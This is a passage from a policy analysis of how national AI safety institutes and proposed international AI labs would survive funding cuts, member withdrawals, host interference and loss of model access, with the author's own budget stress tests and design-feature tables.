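Party politics fits the evidence better. Burnham credits Sunak with creating the institute, and one of its current directors, Henry de Zoete, was Sunak's AI adviser. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, raised it in the House of Commons. Burnham replied by inviting all parties to join the discussion. In the United States, by contrast, Trump inherited an institute closely associated with Biden's AI policy. This is consistent with Lewis's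 finding that American agencies are at greater risk when their opponents take power.

But Britain's institute has not yet faced a hostile government. Labour supported AI safety research before it won the election, and Burnham belongs to the same party as Starmer. The institute's history shows that it can keep its funding when a sympathetic new government takes over, but gives little evidence of what would happen under a prime minister who wanted to close it. Because the institute has no founding law, such a prime minister may be able to do almost anything to it.

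Where the companies are based may also matter. If the United States found a model dangerous, the finding could affect some of the country's most valuable businesses, so presidential advisers and industry leaders have strong reasons to control such findings. British ministers have less to lose from a critical report about an American product. A joint lab might therefore be able to publish more easily if most of its member countries had no frontier companies, but it would then have the same access problem Britain had in September.

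Describing AI safety work as security can bring a lab more money but also reduce its freedom. In Britain, it gave ministers practical reasons to fund the institute, including better warnings about cyberattacks, and made it easier to present AI testing as part of national defence. In the United States, officials used similar concerns about hacking and biological weapons to justify keeping reports private. Founders who use this argument to persuade finance ministries should settle the rules on secrecy before accepting the money.

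Public concern about AI grew in both Britain and the United States during 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the British funding increase to worries about security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Associated Press describes growing public anxiety in the United States, but the American centre got no comparable increase and still could not publish. Public concern may lead politicians to act on AI, but they can do so either by strengthening an independent tester or by taking control of it.

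Two institutes have each gone three years without closing, but these six institute-years provide little evidence about the risk of closure. Even if each institute had a 10 percent chance of closing every year, the chance that both would last three years would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. The record is therefore compatible with an annual risk ten times the 1 percent suggested earlier for a joint lab.

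It is more informative about redirection. If each institute had only the 5 percent yearly risk assumed in the earlier example, the chance that both would be redirected at least once in three years would be about 2 percent:

(1 − 0.95³)² ≈ 0.02

In fact, both governments had changed their institute's name and purpose within twenty months of founding it. This suggests that 5 percent is too low for national institutes, though the calculation assumes the two cases are independent, and they may not be. Britain dropped "safety" from the name less than a month after Trump took office, while it was trying to stay on good terms with Washington. A joint lab could face a lower risk because its members would have to agree on such changes.

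## How proposed AI labs would fare under specific shocks

The members of a joint lab could stop one government from redirecting it only if the founding rules gave them that power. Two of the best-known proposals come from Ho and colleagues and from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. Both describe the lab's research in much more detail than what would happen if a member left or stopped paying.

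The label "CERN for AI", often used for such ideas, covers very different projects. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, lists some of the choices: how much to build on existing companies, whether to replace their work or add to it, what order to take the steps in, and how to commercialise inventions.

### What the proposals decide and leave open

Ho and colleagues want their AI Safety Project to have large computing resources, its own engineers and access to advanced models through agreements with developers. They expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, with many more countries joining later. It could be a treaty organisation, but it doesn't have to be. They propose no funding formula, host or exit rule. Their starting group looks less dependable than it did in 2023, now that the American institute has stopped publishing.

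One of their suggestions is that the project publish its safety findings but let members jointly own its other valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This would raise B, the benefit a member loses by leaving, without making safety research secret. But a lab that mainly tests models may not invent much that companies want to buy.

They also divide research by how much access to a model it needs. Researchers can test a model and attack its safeguards through an online connection, without holding a copy. To study its inner workings, researchers need its weights, the numbers that training produces, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough for this work.

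Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) argues for a Multilateral AI Research Institute with an on-site lab at an established academic institution. A year later, Ho and colleagues described the idea as still exploratory. A university could provide buildings and staff quickly, but Halden's closure shows that a host institute may put its own finances first.

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a much larger organisation that would train large models, develop applications and design hardware as well as do safety research. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate in *CERN for AI* that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That averages at least €10 billion a year, or 50 times the budget of a €200 million safety lab.

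Costs would continue after the third year. CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years. If half of the €25 billion went on chips, replacing them would cost about €3 billion a year. The money would come from the EU, national governments and companies, with extra help from countries hosting the facilities. A project of this size would be as exposed to budget cuts as the Super Collider was.

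CFG wants the EU to create the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a partnership with governments and companies under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The main advantage is speed: EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, began work ten months after it was formally proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation would probably take years. But EuroHPC hired slowly, and the EU's auditors reported that it had only 36 staff in 2023, fewer than the 50 that Debre and Dijkstra associated with a much lower risk of ceasing to exist.

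A new government in one EU country could not repeal a Joint Undertaking alone. But EU governments renegotiate the Union's budget every seven years, and a Joint Undertaking that relies on EU money would have to compete for it each time. Britain, Canada and Switzerland, which CFG wants as founding members, would be in a weaker position. Britain takes part in EuroHPC through its association with the EU's research programmes. If it joined the lab the same way, and a later government ended that association for reasons unrelated to the lab, Britain might lose its place in the lab too.

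CFG's proposed rules would protect the lab better against being redirected than against members leaving. Major decisions could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders, so new members could not outvote them. Members could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the work. For withdrawal, CFG cites the seven-year commitment in CERN's convention but proposes no rule of its own.

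The institution would have to spend at least a quarter of its resources on basic research into making AI reliable and understandable. On CFG's figures, that is at least €2.5 billion a year, far more than the safety lab's whole budget. But members could direct the other three quarters to commercial or military uses without breaking this rule.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, considers a world in which governments are worried enough about advanced AI to cooperate closely. It compares a joint lab with an "AGI Manhattan Project" run by one country, and models the joint lab's governance on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses. It also examines how to prevent leaks and what to do if the research reveals a global threat. Such tight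 security would probably raise the lab's fixed costs and make it harder to run on a reduced budget.

An earlier CIGI proposal, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would go further and permit very high-risk AI only inside an international joint lab. This would strongly discourage countries from leaving the lab, because they would lose their only lawful way to do that work. But a government willing to leave the lab might also leave the convention, and would then no longer be bound by the ban.

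*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two leading AI powers back a single lab instead of racing each other. The lab could have unrivalled access to models and talent, but either government could end it by withdrawing. If each paid half the budget and had an independent 20 percent chance of withdrawing over some period, the chance that at least one would withdraw would be 36 percent (1 − 0.8²).

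Other proposals are for countries that fear depending on those two. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) urges mid-sized "bridge powers" to pool their resources. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) suggests that the G7 countries first share a computing cluster for public-interest research and agree on joint funding and governance later. This would build trust, but the countries would be buying equipment before securing the money to run it, which is how the Mirror Fusion Test Facility ended up idle.

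European researchers have been calling for a CERN for AI for nearly ten years. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, published in Science|Business, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens complain that the Commission's initiatives fall far short, and note that CERN's founders gave it autonomy. Both help run a confederation of AI laboratories, which might benefit from a new institution.

The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced on 2 December that seven European countries had launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI). Its purpose is to work on frontier models and reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese companies, so it is a joint lab but not a safety lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

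Private partners have promised EFAI €800 million over five years, and governments are contributing computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The private money alone comes to €160 million a year, so EFAI could be about as large as the safety lab. France elects a president in spring 2027, just as EFAI is due to open, and Emmanuel Macron cannot stand again. A successor who disliked the project could offer it less computing time, though the private pledges might continue.

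### The case for a treaty instead

Critics of a joint lab can argue that AI safety lacks enforcement, not research. A lab without legal powers could describe dangers in more detail, but companies could ignore it. Founding one would let ministers say they had acted on AI safety while every developer carried on as before. Negotiations over its site and budget would also occupy diplomats who could otherwise work on a treaty with inspections.

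*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities but preserve access to current, safe applications. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation, an inspectorate, a non-proliferation treaty and a US-led partnership of allies and companies. Neither plan centres on a safety lab.

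EFAI strengthens the critics' case. When European governments agreed to fund a joint lab, they chose one that would work on frontier models. A proposed safety lab could easily move in the same direction, because a finance minister can expect jobs and products from a lab that builds models. Even then, the lab might not reach the frontier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000, about 7 percent as much.

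But a treaty would need research too. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, and somebody would have to establish when that point had been reached. Inspectors would also need reliable ways to check what a data centre was doing without exposing its owner's secrets.

Rival governments can develop verification methods together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic monitoring as a way to check compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. This example supports joint research on verification, but the two countries did that research without founding a permanent laboratory.

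The disagreement is about what is holding governments back. A new lab adds little, and may give governments an excuse to delay, if they already know enough to write and enforce limits but lack the will. If they cannot agree on which systems are dangerous or how to inspect them, a lab could make a treaty easier to negotiate. Both obstacles probably exist, so founders could reduce the risk that the lab distracts from a treaty by making verification one of its first tasks and negotiating the treaty at the same time.

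### Networks and expert panels

Other critics accept that governments should cooperate but doubt that they need a new central lab. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that only networked and distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI development. A network can add a member or start a testing exercise without amending a treaty. If one participant has the wrong idea, the others can ignore it, whereas a central lab might commit its whole budget to a mistake.

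This argument is about AI governance in general and applies less well to research that needs expensive shared equipment. The existing network of national institutes can adapt quickly but has little shared money for new problems. Each institute must also negotiate its own access to models, as Britain found in September 2026.

In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier studied CERN's history and concluded that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice. Frazier prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which periodically brings experts together to assess existing research. This would need fewer resources and suit a field whose researchers are spread across many organisations. Its low cost would also help it survive a budget crisis, since few ministries would save much by leaving.

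However, an expert panel depends on other people's findings. If companies stopped sharing their models, the panel could report that nobody knew how dangerous the latest ones were, but it could not test them. The International AI Safety Report already does much of what Frazier recommends. Ho and colleagues suggest that a panel and a research project could work together, so governments might start with the panel and add laboratory work where it finds gaps.

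### A lab that lasts too long

The features that make a lab hard to close also protect it after it stops being useful. AI changes fast enough that this could happen within a few years. Companies might solve the problems the lab was studying, national regulators might take over its tests, or a new kind of AI might make its methods irrelevant. The lab would still be spending €200 million a year and employing researchers who could be useful elsewhere. Because the lab still existed, governments might also assume that somebody was dealing with AI safety.

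An expiry date in the treaty would be an uncertain safeguard, because members could renew the treaty, and few international organisations have ended because their treaties expired.

CFG's proposal is more flexible because each research programme would close after five to seven years, while the institution would continue. Each programme director would first spend three months refining the plan and defending it before experts. Five years is a long time in AI, so a safety lab might choose programmes of two or three years. Researchers would have less job security, but the lab could move its money without a crisis.

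CFG also wants the institution to decide in advance how its governance should change when AI passes certain thresholds. Members of a safety lab could plan its closure the same way. For example, they might agree to vote on closing the lab if it went two years without access to current models. Publishing this trigger would make it harder for staff to argue that conditions were about to improve, but a hostile government could force the vote by blocking access for two years.

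### Three designs with the same budget

The stress test below is the author's own construction. Its numbers are assumptions, chosen to fit the earlier examples, and it compares a treaty lab, a network of national institutes and an endowed foundation. Each spends €200 million a year and needs at least €140 million to do useful work. Ten countries take part in the treaty lab and the network. The host pays €50 million, the largest other member pays €30 million, and eight smaller members pay €15 million each:

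50 + 30 + (8 × 15) = 200

The treaty lab has fixed costs of €20 million for management, buildings and security, which leaves €180 million for research, including computing. It has a reserve of €60 million. A member must give two years' notice before leaving, and seven of the ten members must agree to any change of purpose.

In the network, each country spends the same amount on its own institute. Each institute has fixed costs of €5 million, which leaves the ten with €150 million in total for research. They have no shared reserve or notice period. The country with the largest institute coordinates the network and counts as its host.

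The foundation has a €5 billion endowment and pays out 4 percent of the fund's average value over three years. Like the treaty lab, it has fixed costs of €20 million. Its investment returns normally replace what it spends. The founders cannot take their money back, but the foundation is subject to the host country's ordinary law.

Giving all three designs the same annual budget makes the foundation look better than it should, because its founders have to raise the whole endowment at the start. If they could raise only €1 billion, equal to five years of the treaty lab's income, the foundation would have €40 million a year to spend.

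Charities probably could not fill that gap. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, estimate that private American foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. They want philanthropists to start an interim institution that would help governments coordinate their rules. It would be much cheaper than a lab and could open before any treaty was ready.

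### The largest member other than the host leaves

If the departing member respects the treaty, it pays €60 million during its two years' notice, and the treaty lab loses nothing until the third year. If it stops paying at once, the reserve covers the gap for the same length of time:

60 ÷ 30 = 2 years

After that, research spending falls from €180 million to €150 million, a 17 percent cut. The lab's total income is €170 million, still safely above the €140 million it needs. If the member does pay during its notice period, the lab could use the untouched reserve to delay the cut for another two years.

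The network also loses 17 percent of its research money, because €25 million of its €150 million belongs to the departing institute. The network has no time to prepare for the loss. But that institute may keep working outside the network and publish its results, so the world could lose less research than the network does.

The foundation would lose nothing, because it does not depend on yearly payments. All three would be worse off if the departing country were home to the main AI companies and cut off access to their models.

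### Every member pays a tenth less for three years

The treaty lab loses €20 million a year, or €60 million in total. The assumed reserve happens to be exactly that size, so it covers the loss but is then empty. Without a reserve, research spending would fall by 11 percent. The members would still owe the €60 million, and the lab might recover some of it in better years.

The network's research money falls by 13 percent, from €150 million to €130 million. Smaller institutes lose a larger share because their fixed costs do not shrink. An institute with a budget of €15 million, of which €10 million was for research, loses €1.5 million, or 15 percent of its research money.

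Cooperation could fall much further. Suppose the institutes spend a fifth of their research money, €30 million, on joint work. If they protect their national projects and take the whole €20 million cut from joint work, spending on joint work falls by two thirds. Every institute would stay open, but the network would be close to a zombie organisation.

The foundation has no members to cut its payments. But a recession that squeezes governments may also reduce the value of its investments. If the fund falls by a fifth at the start of the first year and does not recover, the payouts are:

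- first year: 4% × (5 + 5 + 4) ÷ 3 billion ≈ €187 million
- second year: 4% × (5 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 billion ≈ €173 million
- third year: 4% × 4 billion = €160 million

The foundation loses €80 million over three years, more than the treaty lab does, and its income stays low until markets recover. It would lose nothing if markets did not fall.

Two shocks at once would use up the treaty lab's reserve faster. If the €30 million member stopped paying and the others cut their contributions by a tenth, income would fall to €153 million. The reserve would cover the €47 million gap for about fifteen months. After that, research spending would be 26 percent below normal, but the lab would still be above its minimum.

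### The host tries to redirect the work

To change the treaty lab's purpose, the host needs support from six of the other nine members. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of agreeing, the host has about a 0.3 percent chance of success. If a change in political mood raises each member's chance of agreeing to 40 percent, the host's chance rises to about 10 percent. The voting rule therefore protects the lab well against one hostile government but much less well against a political shift across many countries.

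A host that loses the vote could stop paying its €50 million. The reserve would last about fourteen months, after which research spending would fall by 28 percent. Total income would be €150 million, just above the minimum. The host could do more damage by refusing visas or cutting off electricity, because no reserve can replace either one. A second site would let part of the work continue if it had its own computers and copies of the data.

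In the network, the coordinating government can redirect its own institute without asking anyone. That would affect €45 million of research, or 30 percent of the total, but the other nine institutes could carry on and choose a new coordinator, as the existing network did in 2025.

The foundation is the most exposed because its money, trustees and staff are all under one country's law. A determined parliament might be able to change its purpose completely. Courts could prevent this in many countries, and the founders could keep the endowment in a second country. But nine other governments would have no formal vote, and all €180 million of research could be at risk.

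### Developers withdraw access to their models

If half of the research in each design needs access to unreleased models and every developer withdraws that access, the treaty lab and the foundation would each have to redesign or stop €90 million of research, and the network €75 million. Extra funding would not restore the access.

Researchers could move some of this work to open-weight models, which lag behind the leading closed ones, or to closed models that companies had already released. But they could no longer help fix a dangerous model before its release.

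The designs do differ in their chances of regaining access. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could be well placed to broker access to leading models, but questions how much companies' voluntary promises are worth without firm regulation. Governments in the treaty lab or the network could require testing by law before a model goes on sale in their countries, and a company that refused would lose those customers. The foundation could only ask for access or offer something in return.

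### How the results compare

The percentages show how much research each design would lose or have to suspend.

| Shock | Treaty lab | Network of national institutes | Endowed foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest non-host member leaves | None for at least two years, then 17% | 17% at once | None |
| All members pay a tenth less for three years | None, but the reserve is empty | 13% | None, or 7%, 15% and 22% in successive years if markets fall by a fifth |
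| Host tries to redirect the work | If the host stops paying, none for about fourteen months, then 28% | 30% at once | Up to 100% |
| Developers withdraw access | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The treaty lab does well mainly because it has a reserve. Without one, it would suffer the same proportional damage as the network if a member immediately stopped paying. A network could also have a common reserve, but its participants would need a legal body to hold the money.

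The assumption about fixed costs is unfair to the network in one respect, because governments might spend the network's extra €30 million in fixed costs anyway. Britain and several other countries already pay for national institutes and would probably keep them if a joint lab opened. In that case, the sensible comparison is between improving the network and adding a lab to it.

The foundation's results show that a host can still interfere with a lab's research even when the other members can't take away its money. A treaty lab with a modest endowment would have some of the advantages of both designs, because it could keep a core of researchers whatever its members did, and the treaty would still give every member a say in its purpose.

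### Design features and the evidence for them

Few of the features founders might choose have strong statistical support. Debre and Dijkstra, for instance, found no clear link between withdrawal clauses and survival. Most of the evidence comes from rules other organisations have adopted, from individual cases and from arithmetic. Some features also conflict with each other. For example, a guaranteed right to publish may make companies less willing to share their models.

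| Feature | Shock it addresses | Cost or drawback | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years' exit notice | A member leaves | Some governments may refuse to join, and a hostile one may stop paying anyway | Treaty texts, and the American exit from WHO |
| Cap on any one member's share | The largest payer leaves | Other members must pay more or accept a smaller lab | ESA's 25 percent rule, and arithmetic showing that a cap alone may not help |
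| Budget for several years | Elections and yearly spending cuts | Members have less freedom to respond to a crisis, and computing forecasts soon go out of date | Practice at ESA and Halden, without a controlled comparison |
| Reserve fund | Temporary cuts, or a member that stops paying | The money does no research while it waits, and finance ministries may want it back | Mainly arithmetic |
| Second site | The host obstructs or redirects the work | The lab pays twice for some buildings, security and managers | Inference, with some support from the test ban commission's many stations |
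| Independent appointments | A government installs a loyal director or removes a critical one | Members find it harder to replace a bad director | The removal of the American centre's director, and Gray's study of staff in economic organisations |
| Right to publish | A government or company suppresses findings | Careless publication could help attackers, and companies may share less | CERN's convention, and the American centre's pause in publishing |
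| Guaranteed model access | Developers, or their home government, withdraw models | Members must pass laws and may face a trade dispute | Britain's loss of access in 2026 shows the need, but no comparable guarantee has yet faced a test |
| Review date | The lab becomes outdated, or a new government wants a say | Every review is a chance to close or redirect the lab | Halden's repeated renewals, and arithmetic on compounding risks |
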